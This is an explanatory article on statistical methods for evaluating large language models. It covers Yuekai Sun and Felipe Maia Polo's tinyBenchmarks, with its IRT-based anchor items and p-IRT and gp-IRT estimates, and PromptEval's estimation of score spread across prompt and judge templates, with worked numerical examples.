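# Yuekai Sun's statistical methods for evaluating large language models

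## Why does testing a language model call for statistics?

Yuekai Sun is a statistician at the University of Michigan. With Felipe Maia Polo, Mikhail Yurochkin and other colleagues, Sun studies how to estimate what a large language model (a program trained on text that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) would score on a long test after giving it only a short one. The long test is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring each answer, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A model's full-benchmark score is its average over every item. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark with subjects as different as marketing and elementary mathematics, has about 14,000 items.

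### The price of a full test

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) cite the example of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks from Stanford, on which testing a single model can take over 4,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) or cost over $10,000 in fees to the model's provider. These figures date from 2022 and are near the top of the range. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which tinyBenchmarks co-author Leshem Choshen helped write, gives the full range as $85 to $10,926 for models behind a paid interface and 540 to 4,200 GPU hours for models that the testers ran themselves.

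Developers also pay for testing repeatedly, because they test snapshots of a model during training and then test it again with different prompts and settings. Pythia, a family of small research models, includes 2,464 released snapshots, and testing that many can cost more than training did. Some benchmarks have no simple answer key, so developers must pay for grading as well. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, and the judge's provider charges for its use.

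By 2026 the most expensive tests were those of agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face reports about $40,000 for one pass of 9 models over 9 agent benchmarks, and up to $2,829 for one run of a single benchmark, GAIA. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per run. Grading accounts for $1,320 of that, or $66 a paper, with a cheap judge model; a stronger judge would cost about $830 a paper. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a response to the same problem, since solving one agent task often costs hundreds of dollars. Testers can't safely save money by stopping an agent early, because AISI found in 2026 that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks.

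Running fewer items is therefore appealing. Yotam Perlitz and colleagues showed in 2023 that HELM could be made 100 to 200 times smaller and still rank models in nearly the same order. The savings are much smaller for agent benchmarks, which are now the most expensive to run. Hugging Face puts the best reduction so far for these at 2 to 3.5 times.

### Sun and the team

According to Sun's *Curriculum Vitae*, Sun earned a doctorate in computational and mathematical engineering at Stanford, joined Michigan in 2016 and received tenure there in 2023. Since 2025, Sun has also been an academic collaborator at Meta and a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

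Much of his earlier work concerns fairness and distribution shift, which occurs when a system is used on data unlike the data it learned from. Sun's *Research* page gives the example of polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from their genes. These scores are many times less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most subjects in the underlying studies were European. Sun, Yurochkin and others also built methods for individual fairness, the requirement that an algorithm treat similar inputs similarly. This had seemed impractical because nobody had a good way to define "similar" for most tasks, so part of their work was learning that definition from data.

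On the same page, Sun argues more generally that AI systems go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, that training data seldom covers the variety of the world, and that statistics can make the systems more reliable and safer. Sun lists the benchmark papers under evaluation and safety, where the aim is to "anticipate and manage AI risks". The same section includes work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, and OpenAI supported this work with a $102,000 grant. Distribution shift is fairly directly linked to benchmark testing, because a short test relies on how earlier models behaved and a new model may behave differently.

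Maia Polo is first author of both central papers and corresponding author of *tinyBenchmarks*, on which Sun is fourth of six authors. Sun and the Michigan statistician Moulinath Banerjee jointly supervised Maia Polo's doctorate, and the University of Michigan's *Doctoral Graduation* (2026) programme lists Maia Polo among that April's PhD graduates. Sun and Maia Polo wrote *tinyBenchmarks* with Lucas Weber of Pompeu Fabra University, Choshen of IBM Research and MIT, Gongjun Xu of Michigan, and Yurochkin of IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. All six except Gongjun Xu also worked on *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, the PromptEval paper, which is about how scores vary with the wording of the prompt. Ronald Xu, Mírian Silva, Onkar Bhardwaj and Allysson Flavio Melo de Oliveira joined them on that paper.

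### How wrong can a short test be?

Suppose a model would get 70% of a benchmark's items right, and a tester picks 100 items at random. Each pick has a 70% chance of landing on an item the model answers correctly. A single 0-or-1 result of this kind has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the average of 100 independent results has a variance of 0.21 / 100. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's score and the true one:

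√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

About one time in twenty, the sample score will be off by more than 9 points, so a 70% model can look like a 61% or 79% model by chance. With 14,000 items, the standard error is about 0.4 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items, and getting it down to one point takes 2,100.

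Comparing models is harder still. If two such models are each tested on their own 100 random items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6.5 points. Giving both models the same items usually reduces this error, because an easy set tends to raise both scores. Even so, many published gaps are too small to mean much. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for this kind of analysis, finds that on one public leaderboard a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant.

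These numbers also help in judging the results of Sun's team. The team reports estimation error, which is the absolute difference between the estimated and true full-benchmark scores, averaged over models. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.7 points. Maia Polo and colleagues report about 2 points with 100 chosen items. Random sampling would need some 330 items to match that.

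### Two things a score can measure

A tester who has run all 14,000 items has none left to sample and knows the full-benchmark score, apart from any randomness in the model's answers. It seems odd, then, that an error of 0.4 points remains. What quantity is still being estimated?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats its items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The aim is to learn the model's average score over that whole population, so even the score on the full benchmark is only an estimate. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of items and to print the standard error in parentheses beside every score.

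The simple formula can badly understate this error when items come in groups, such as five questions about one passage of text. In the extreme case, a model gets each group of five entirely right or entirely wrong. A test of 100 items then holds only 20 independent results, and the standard error rises from 4.6 points to √(0.21 / 20), or about 10.2 points. Miller found that on real benchmarks, standard errors that account for such grouping can be over three times those from the simple formula.

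*tinyBenchmarks* estimates a model's score on the fixed benchmark. That is the right target for someone who wants to fill in a row of a leaderboard without running every item. It is less useful for someone who wants to know whether a model is good at, say, law, because even a method that recovered the MMLU law score perfectly from a handful of items would inherit whatever error the full set of law items carries. The super-population is also hypothetical, and no standard error covers the kinds of legal question that the benchmark's writers would never have thought to include.

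AISI's later HiBayES uses hierarchical models to handle small and grouped data. Repeated attempts are grouped within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and the variation at each level is estimated separately. If a subdomain has few results, its estimate moves towards the average of the larger group, and it moves further when there are fewer results. The output is a range of plausible values for each ability, which is particularly useful for agent tasks. If an agent solves a task in all five of its attempts, the textbook formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 5), or zero, which is not credible. When AISI compared two models across subdomains, though, the differences were much like those from conventional tests, so in that comparison HiBayES mainly gave a better account of the uncertainty.

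### What the difficulty of an item adds

Everything so far treats items as interchangeable. Educational testers gave that up long ago. Tests such as the GRE and the SAT draw on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each item has one property, its difficulty:

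chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance on an easy item of difficulty −1, where the gap is 2, and a 27% chance on a hard item of difficulty 2, where the gap is −1.

In a large benchmark where half the items are that easy and half are that hard, the model's expected score is midway between 88% and 27%, or about 57.5%. A tester draws ten items at random and happens to get seven easy ones and three hard ones. (A split at least that uneven occurs about a third of the time.) The model answers seven correctly, so its raw score is 70%, which is far too high because the draw contained more easy items than hard ones. A tester who knows the difficulties can correct for this by finding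 the ability at which a model's expected score on these ten items is exactly seven. That ability is about 1.02, and a model with it would score about 58% on the full benchmark.

How much this helps depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. In the example, about 38% of the variance in a random sample's score comes from whether the items drawn happen to be easy or hard, and the rest comes from chance in the individual answers. Knowing the difficulties removes that 38%. With 100 items, the standard error drops from 4.9 points to 3.9, the same reduction that testing another 60 items would give. Drawing exactly 50 easy and 50 hard items would work equally well here, but it also requires knowing the difficulties.

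Knowing the difficulties also helps in choosing which items to run. Under the Rasch model, an answer is most informative about a language model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. One item at that difficulty provides as much information as 2.4 of the easy items above. An item that every model gets right doesn't help distinguish between them.

The statistician estimates the properties of the items, such as their difficulty, from the results of source models, which are earlier models that have already run every item. For many popular benchmarks, these item-by-item results are free to download. The target model, the new one under test, then runs only a few items. The statistician keeps the item properties fixed and uses the target model's answers only to estimate its ability.

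Maia Polo and colleagues use a richer version than Rasch's. A single ability puts all models on one ladder, which fits poorly if one model is strong in mathematics and weak in law while another is the reverse. Their formula therefore gives each model several abilities, θ, and gives each item a set of weights, α, for how heavily it draws on each of them, plus one number, β, that acts as its difficulty:

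chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·θ + β))

With one ability and every weight equal to 1, this is the Rasch model. Researchers had applied IRT to language models since at least 2016 to measure ability, spot benchmarks that no longer separate good models from better ones, and rank models with adaptive tests. Maia Polo and colleagues believed they were the first to use it to estimate a model's actual benchmark score from a few items.

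Fauss (2025), in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?*, written for ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, argues that neither benchmarks nor traditional tests suit modern language models, which show human-like abilities without human-like cognition. This is a serious objection to interpreting θ as intelligence, or as anything a GRE score might mean for a person, but a weaker objection to predicting benchmark scores. Prediction requires only that items that were hard for the source models are also hard for the target model, which a tester can check by running some target models on the full benchmark and comparing the results.

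## Can 100 questions stand in for a whole benchmark?

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues used public results for several hundred models to test how accurately a small number of items can predict a model's score on a whole benchmark. They first choose which items the target model will run, then use its answers to estimate its full-benchmark score.

### Choosing the items

The simplest approach they tried is stratified random sampling, which Perlitz and colleagues had used to shrink HELM. It draws nearly the same number of random questions from each part of the benchmark and weights them equally. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a sample of 100 contains two questions from each of 43 subjects and one from each of the other 14. This method needs no source models, but the result still depends heavily on which questions are drawn, since one or two must represent a whole subject.

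Another approach is to look for items that duplicate each other. If each source model gets two items either both right or both wrong, running both is a waste. The team described each item by a list of its results, with one 0 or 1 per source model, or about 300 entries for MMLU. They grouped the items with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places 100 centres among the items, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

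The item closest to each centre becomes the anchor item for its cluster, and its weight is the share of the benchmark that the cluster contains. If 420 of 14,000 items fall in one cluster, its anchor has a weight of 3%. The target model runs only the 100 anchors, and its anchor score is the total weight of those it answers correctly. (MMLU's official score gives every subject equal importance, so the team adjusted the weights to count items from small subjects more heavily.)

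Clustering questions by correctness can group questions that test different knowledge. A chemistry question and a law question can have almost the same list of results because strong general-purpose models answer both correctly and weak ones answer neither. If the chemistry question is the anchor for both, it would be a poor guide to how a model trained specially on law does on the law question. Clustering also gets harder as the lists get longer, because distances between points become less informative in higher dimensions.

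The approach the team preferred replaces the long list with the item's fitted IRT parameters, at most 16 numbers. These are the weights α and the difficulty β in the formula introduced earlier:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·θ + β))

The product α·θ multiplies the item's weights by the model's abilities, θ, entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a hypothetical language model has two abilities, θ = (1.5, −0.5), and answers an item with α = (1, 0.2) and β = 0.4. Then α·θ − β = 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. For an item with the same β but α = (0.2, 1), which relies mostly on the weaker ability, the chance drops to 35%. In a one-ability statistical model with equal weights, these two items would be equally hard.

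The software infers the abilities from patterns in the source models' results, so they may not match familiar subjects such as mathematics or law. The team tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and kept the number that best predicted results they had held back. They fitted all the parameters by variational inference, a fast approximate form of Bayesian estimation.

K-means then groups items with similar α and β, and the anchors and weights follow as before. On MMLU, this produced more even weights than clustering by correctness, so the estimate depended less on a few heavily weighted questions.

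### Filling in the missing answers

The tester now has the target model's answers to 100 items, plus α and β for all 14,000. With α and β fixed, the tester finds the θ that makes those 100 answers most likely, which is the same calculation as a logistic regression. The formula then gives a predicted chance of success on each of the other 13,900 items.

The full-benchmark score depends on all 14,000 answers, and the tester knows only 100 of them. The p-IRT estimate (short for performance-IRT) replaces each unknown 0 or 1 with its predicted chance:

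p-IRT = (correct answers on the items run + sum of predicted chances on the rest) / number of items

Suppose the model gets 72 of its 100 items right, and its predicted chances of getting the other 13,900 right average 68%. The p-IRT estimate is then (72 + 9,452) / 14,000, or 68.0%. The observed answers have only 0.7% of the weight, and the predictions have the rest. If the model had got 62 right and the predictions had stayed the same, the estimate would have dropped by 0.07 points. In practice the predictions would change too, because the 100 answers determine θ, and they affect the estimate almost entirely through θ.

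Forecasting lets the tester estimate θ with answers from several datasets at once. This helps because it is hard to infer ten or fifteen abilities from 100 right-or-wrong answers. If the model has also answered 100 items from each of five other datasets, the tester can use all 600 answers.

Maia Polo and colleagues also proved in Proposition 4.1 that, as the number of items run grows, the p-IRT estimate converges to the expected full-benchmark score given the observed answers. No other estimate based on those answers has a smaller mean squared error than this expected score. The proof uses the fact that the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 1/4. As long as the entries of α aren't arbitrarily large, a small error in θ therefore causes only a small error in each predicted chance, and the average prediction error shrinks to zero as the error in θ does.

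The proposition's main limitation is its assumptions. It treats the true α and β of every item as known, but a tester has only estimates from the source models. It also assumes that the estimate of θ converges to the true value and that the IRT formula correctly describes how models answer. If the formula is wrong, the "true" chances in the proof aren't the real ones. Even if all the assumptions hold, the proposition gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't bound the error at 100 items, and the case for using p-IRT at that size is empirical.

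### Combining the two estimates

The anchor score and p-IRT tend to go wrong in different ways. The anchor score depends heavily on a few answers, so it is noisy when there are few items and improves as the tester adds more. p-IRT is steadier, but if the IRT formula fits badly, the estimate is biased, and running some more items doesn't cure that. The team's final estimate, gp-IRT (generalised p-IRT), is a weighted average of both:

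gp-IRT = λ × anchor score + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

To choose λ, the team treated the anchor score as unbiased with variance v, and p-IRT as having a bias b but no variance. Under those simplifications the expected squared error of the average is λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest when λ = b² / (v + b²). For n randomly chosen items, v is s²/n, where s² is the variance of the item scores, averaged over the source models. That gives

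λ = b² / (s²/n + b²)

For anchor items, the team divides s² by 4, which assumes that an anchor score has half the standard deviation of a random sample's score. The 4 is a default setting with no derivation. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which uses gp-IRT as a comparison method, keeps the same value.

The tester must also estimate b. The team splits the source models into two groups and fits the IRT model on one. For each model in the other group, they estimate its abilities from half of the items and predict its score on the remaining half. Their estimate of b is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores. This measures how far off the predictions usually are but ignores whether they were too high or too low, so it isn't strictly a bias.

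As an invented example, let b = 0.03 and s² = 0.20, with n = 100 anchor items. Then b² is 0.0009 and s²/4n is 0.0005, so λ = 0.0009 / 0.0014, or about 0.64. If the anchor score is 72% and p-IRT is 68%, gp-IRT is 0.64 × 72 + 0.36 × 68, or about 70.6%. With only 30 items, s²/4n rises to about 0.0017 and λ falls to about 0.35. The same two scores would then combine to 69.4%, because the anchor score is less reliable with fewer items while the p-IRT forecast is as reliable as before.

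The formula for the squared error also gives the expected benefit of combining the two estimates. At 100 items, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 2.2 points for the anchor score alone, 3 for p-IRT alone and 1.8 for gp-IRT, which combines them. Combining them helps more at 30 items, where the typical error is 4.1 points for the anchor score alone and 2.4 for gp-IRT.

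All of this depends on b, which comes from the source models. Suppose the target model is unusual and p-IRT is off by 6 points for it, while the tester still uses b = 0.03. The typical error of gp-IRT is then 2.6 points, worse than the 2.2 from the anchor score alone. The tester might not be able to detect this problem from the 100 answers.

### What the experiments found

The team tested the method on four benchmarks, using results for models from 2023 and early 2024. They call each dataset within a benchmark a scenario. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, has six scenarios, including MMLU, which the team also analysed separately because it is popular.

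| Benchmark | Total items | Models | Harder split | Items run at 100 per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | about 29,000 | 395 | by date | 600 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 395 | by date | 100 |
| HELM Lite | about 10,000 | 30 | by developer | 1,000 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 | by date | 100 |

For each benchmark, they used some models as source models and treated the rest as target models, whose true scores they already knew. They first split the models at random, which makes for a fairly easy test because each target model has close contemporaries among the source models. For a harder test, they used the newest quarter of the models as targets. HELM Lite had no dates, so there they put all of a developer's models, such as OpenAI's, in either the source group or the target group.

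Some scores on HELM and AlpacaEval are fractions instead of 0 or 1, which the IRT formula can't handle directly. The team turned them into 0s and 1s with a cut-off for each scenario, chosen so that the share of results above it matched the average score.

With 100 items per scenario, the best methods had an average estimation error of about 2 points on all four benchmarks. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 items per scenario were enough, or 180 out of 29,000 in total. The reduction was much smaller on HELM Lite (about tenfold) and AlpacaEval (about eightfold).

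Averages can hide large errors on individual models. On MMLU, the error exceeded 4 points for only one of 99 target models from a random split, and that model had an extremely low score. Random sampling needed more than 400 MMLU items to match gp-IRT with 100. On AlpacaEval it needed 200, so gp-IRT only halved the number of items needed.

An error of 2 points can still reverse the order of two models that are a point apart. The team found that the estimates ranked models well overall, but their sample covered a wide range of ability, which made ranking easier than it would be among models with similar scores. They had dropped leaderboard models that scored below about 30% on MMLU and picked from the rest at even intervals down the ranking.

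The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, that Maia Polo and colleagues give in their software notes for the 100-item sets they released. The last column comes from a separate analysis in their notes for testers, in which they estimated each model's abilities from all six leaderboard scenarios together.

| Scenario | Anchor score | p-IRT | gp-IRT | gp-IRT, all six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
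| ARC (school science) | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Winogrande (working out what a word refers to) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | not applicable |

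On GSM8K, the p-IRT forecast was worse than the anchor score, but combining the two in gp-IRT beat both. This illustrates why the team didn't rely on p-IRT alone. On HellaSwag and AlpacaEval, however, gp-IRT with separately fitted abilities did slightly worse than the anchor score. This seems to conflict with the paper's report that the IRT correction always matched or improved the uncorrected score.

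The way the team chose the released sets probably explains at least part of this. They built five versions of each set from different random starting points and released the one whose anchor score was most accurate on the test models. The errors in the table also come from test models, so they are likely somewhat too low, especially in the anchor-score column.

### Newer and more specialised models

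To be of much use for testing new models, a method must also work on models unlike its source models. In the main experiment, the newest quarter of the leaderboard models covered only about three weeks, and most of the methods performed well. The team then ran a harder test, with only the oldest quarter as source models and the other three quarters as targets. This extended the test period to three months for the leaderboard and six for AlpacaEval, and the errors of gp-IRT with IRT-based anchors were similar. The result is encouraging, although six months is a short time in this field.

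The team also used MMLU to test 40 models that developers had tuned for areas such as code, biology and finance. Anchors chosen by correctness were clearly less accurate on these models than on ordinary ones, as one would expect if the patterns they relied on were partly accidental. Anchors chosen by IRT parameters were only slightly less accurate. This result was a large part of why the team used IRT anchors in the released sets.

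The team also tried choosing questions adaptively, as some computerised exams do, using each answer to help choose the next question. Early results on MMLU were more accurate than with a fixed set. Their version took over five minutes to run, compared with a few seconds for the ordinary calculation, but that is little compared with the time it takes to test a large model. Adaptive testing also prevents the tester from running all 100 questions at once, because later questions depend on earlier answers.

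Maia Polo and colleagues name large changes in the models as the main limitation. They expect bigger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones correctly, which could result from a new architecture or very different training data. A rapid rise in capabilities could also cause errors, because the method would have to extrapolate beyond the source models. They advise periodically choosing new items and refitting the IRT parameters with results from newer models. The savings therefore depend on others continuing to run newer models on the full benchmark and publish the item-by-item results.

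### Who uses it

The team released the small datasets with a Python package that calculates all three estimates. Weber and others then added the six leaderboard sets to *lm-evaluation-harness*, a widely used open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI, according to the version 0.4.3 notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues. With the package installed, a tester can run tinyMMLU there by name and get the gp-IRT estimate. Newer versions of the program can give results that differ from the original leaderboard's. The team expects the method to keep working well but tells people to use it at their own risk.

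Maia Polo and colleagues' Hugging Face page lists about 6,700 downloads for tinyMMLU and between 5,000 and 6,500 for each of the other five leaderboard sets, but only 79 for the AlpacaEval set.

Other researchers have adapted the method. *MERGE³* (2025) applies it to model merging, in which developers combine existing models into a new one without further training. An evolutionary search for a good combination has to score many candidates, and IRT-based estimates reduce the computation enough for the search to run on a consumer graphics card. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses tinyBenchmarks as a baseline, with 100 anchors and ten abilities, and repeats the whole fit for each new benchmark and group of source models. However, it uses the version that picks anchors by correctness, which did worse on specialised models in the original tests.

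## How much do the prompt and the judge change the score?

Testers put each benchmark item inside a prompt template, the fixed wording and formatting around it. A benchmark score usually comes from a single template, so even a perfect estimate of that score could differ from what the same model would score with another template.

### Early evidence that wording matters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of each prompt, such as capital letters, line breaks and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points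 in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points in another format.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, producing about 6.5 million answers. Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, they found two valid wordings under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

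### Is the scoring to blame?

Both teams graded answers mechanically. Sclar and colleagues mainly ranked the possible answers by the probability the model assigned to each, and counted an item as correct if the right answer came first. For the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues required the output to match the expected text exactly. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in a different form, and a new template can easily change that form.

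Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and graded the answers both mechanically and with a judge model that compared each answer with the correct one. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's score across templates was 28 points with mechanical grading and 0.5 with the judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the mechanical grader recognises equivalent expressions, model rankings were about as consistent with mechanical grading as with the judge.

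Some sensitivity to the prompt template remained, however. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 when the judge did the grading. Human graders also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions, and on 48% of them at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average score can stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but someone who needs the answer to one question can still get a wrong answer because of the template.

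In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that larger and newer models were still sensitive to prompt changes, though how sensitive depended on the type of change. They asked models to write out the letter of their answer, so grading by probabilities can't explain the results. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or merged words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

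Evidence on the models of late 2026 is thinner and mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' decisions across 262 reworded prompts. *AlienBench* (2026), a creativity test, includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The median correlation between its scores under two wordings was 0.75, but some of the disagreement is chance because there were only ten responses per wording. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models on a summarisation task under three prompt variants. About 84% of model pairs stayed in the same order, and most of the changes were among mid-ranked models with similar scores.

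The 76-point gaps are therefore a poor guide to current models with sound grading. Rewording the instructions now seems to move most average scores by a few points at most, still enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

### How PromptEval works

Maia Polo and colleagues designed PromptEval to estimate a model's scores under many templates, using about as many evaluations as it takes to test a few. They picture a grid with one row per template and one column per item. Each cell holds the model's score, 1 or 0, on that item with that template, and a template's score is the average of its row. The template scores form the performance distribution. Its median describes typical performance, its 5% quantile is roughly what a user with no skill at prompting would get, and its 95% quantile is roughly what an expert would get. For MMLU with 100 templates, the grid has about 1.4 million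 cells per model.

PromptEval runs a small share of the cells and predicts the rest with the same logistic formula as the Rasch model, but with templates in place of test-takers:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(template strength − item difficulty))

All the answers come from the one model under test, so the basic method needs no source models, unlike *tinyBenchmarks*.

The procedure has four steps.

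1. Choose the cells to run. The software picks a template with the fewest runs so far, then pairs it with one of the least-used items that the template hasn't yet had, and repeats until the budget is gone. Purely random selection would leave some templates with hardly any answers.
2. Fit the formula to the results. With 200 answers spread over 100 templates, each template has only two, which is too few to estimate its strength separately. PromptEval can instead calculate strength from features of the template's text, so that similar templates share evidence. One version counts things like colons and line breaks. Another uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model produces to represent the text's meaning, cut down to 25 numbers. Items can have features too, but these didn't help in early tests, so each item keeps its own difficulty. The fit is an ordinary logistic regression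 and takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. Fill in the unseen cells with predicted chances, as p-IRT does, and average each row.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles. With 100 templates, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest score.

The grid below is an invented example with three templates and six items. Whole numbers are actual results, and decimals are predicted chances. The strengths and difficulties in brackets are assumed, because six answers are far too few to estimate them.

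| Template | Item 1 (−2) | Item 2 (−1) | Item 3 (0) | Item 4 (0) | Item 5 (1) | Item 6 (2) | Average of actual results | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 68% |
| B (0.5) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.18 | 50% | 59% |
| C (0) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 100% | 56% |

Template C has the highest score on its actual results only because it was given the two easiest items. Once predictions fill in the missing results, it has the lowest score, and the spread between templates falls from 50 points to 12.

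### What the theorem promises

Maia Polo and colleagues proved that PromptEval is consistent. As the numbers of templates and items both grow, each estimated quantile and the estimated distribution as a whole converge to the true ones. This can hold even if the share of cells that the tester runs shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes that the features have bounded size, that every template has the same number of unseen items, and that this number grows fast enough relative to the number of templates. The strongest assumption is that the logistic formula is correct and its fitted coefficients converge to their true values. Under this formula, a good template raises the odds of success by the same factor on every item, so the formula would be wrong for a template that helps with calculations but hurts on word problems.

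The team notes that the coefficients converge under mild conditions when the number of features is fixed. But in their experiments each item has its own difficulty, so the number of coefficients grows with the benchmark and that result doesn't directly apply. As with p-IRT, the theorem gives no error bound for a small budget.

### What the tests found

The team ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates, treating each of the 57 subjects as a separate task. They also used two sets of results from Mizrahi and colleagues. The first covers 11 models on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with 136 to 188 templates per task. The second covers 16 models on 10 tasks from LMentry, which tests simple language skills such as finding a rhyme, with 226 to 259 templates per task. The BIG-bench Hard scores rely on exact matching, so the objection from Hua and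 colleagues applies to them directly.

For each model and task, the team ran PromptEval on 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 answers and compared the estimates with results from the full grid. Two hundred answers are about 1% of a typical grid and slightly fewer than one ordinary run of an average MMLU subject produces. PromptEval estimated medians accurately with 200 answers, but usually needed more for extreme quantiles. Overall, the team says good estimates require the equivalent of two to four single-template runs.

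Every version of PromptEval beat simply averaging each template's actual results, and the versions with template features did best. Embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks, but counts of punctuation and similar features did poorly on LMentry. Fine-tuning the embedding model on other models' results improved some estimates but requires a lot of existing test data. PromptEval's advantage was smaller when the team kept only a fifth of the templates, as expected, since each template then got five times as many answers.

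Plain averages work badly here because noise looks like sensitivity to the prompt. Suppose all 100 templates have a true score of exactly 70%. With two answers each, about 9 templates will score 0% and 49 will score 100% by luck, so the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles would be 0% and 100%. Even with 1,600 answers, or 16 per template, the estimates would be around 50% and 88%.

PromptEval, by contrast, may underestimate the spread of scores across templates, although this is an inference and the team doesn't report it. Its formula predicts the same chances of success for two templates with the same features, even if an unmeasured quirk of one makes the model fail. Missing such quirks would pull the estimates for unusual templates towards the middle. The estimated 5% quantile could then be too high, which matters most to someone who wants to know how badly a model might do.

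On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst of the 100 templates averaged around 10 points within a subject for most models. Across the whole benchmark the gaps were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. The 10-point gap is between extremes, so typical variation is smaller. If scores follow a bell curve, the range of 100 of them is about five standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation about 2 points. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.5 to 2 points when a judge scored the answers. The two teams disagree about the cause of prompt sensitivity, but their numbers on these benchmarks are fairly close.

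No template was best for all models, but Gemma-7B-it did best with much the same templates across subjects. Its top-ranked template had commas between nearly all the words. PromptEval can also search for the best template for a given model, and it chose better ones than an earlier method with the same budget. Such searches need care, because *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes when testers collect only a few answers.

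The user of the method still has to choose the templates, which the team names as a key challenge. Every quantile describes the supplied pool, with each template counting equally. Adding 20 clumsy templates would lower the 5% quantile even if the model stayed the same. The quantiles would reflect what real users experience only if the pool resembled the prompts they write.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

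The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the score. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the judge's instructions and had GPT-4o-mini use them to grade four models of similar ability on AlpacaEval 2.0. The models' ranking changed in 36% of the versions. Some versions also raised or lowered all four scores, which would not by itself affect the ranking. PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores from 1,600 of the 80,500 possible judgements, again more accurately than plain averages.

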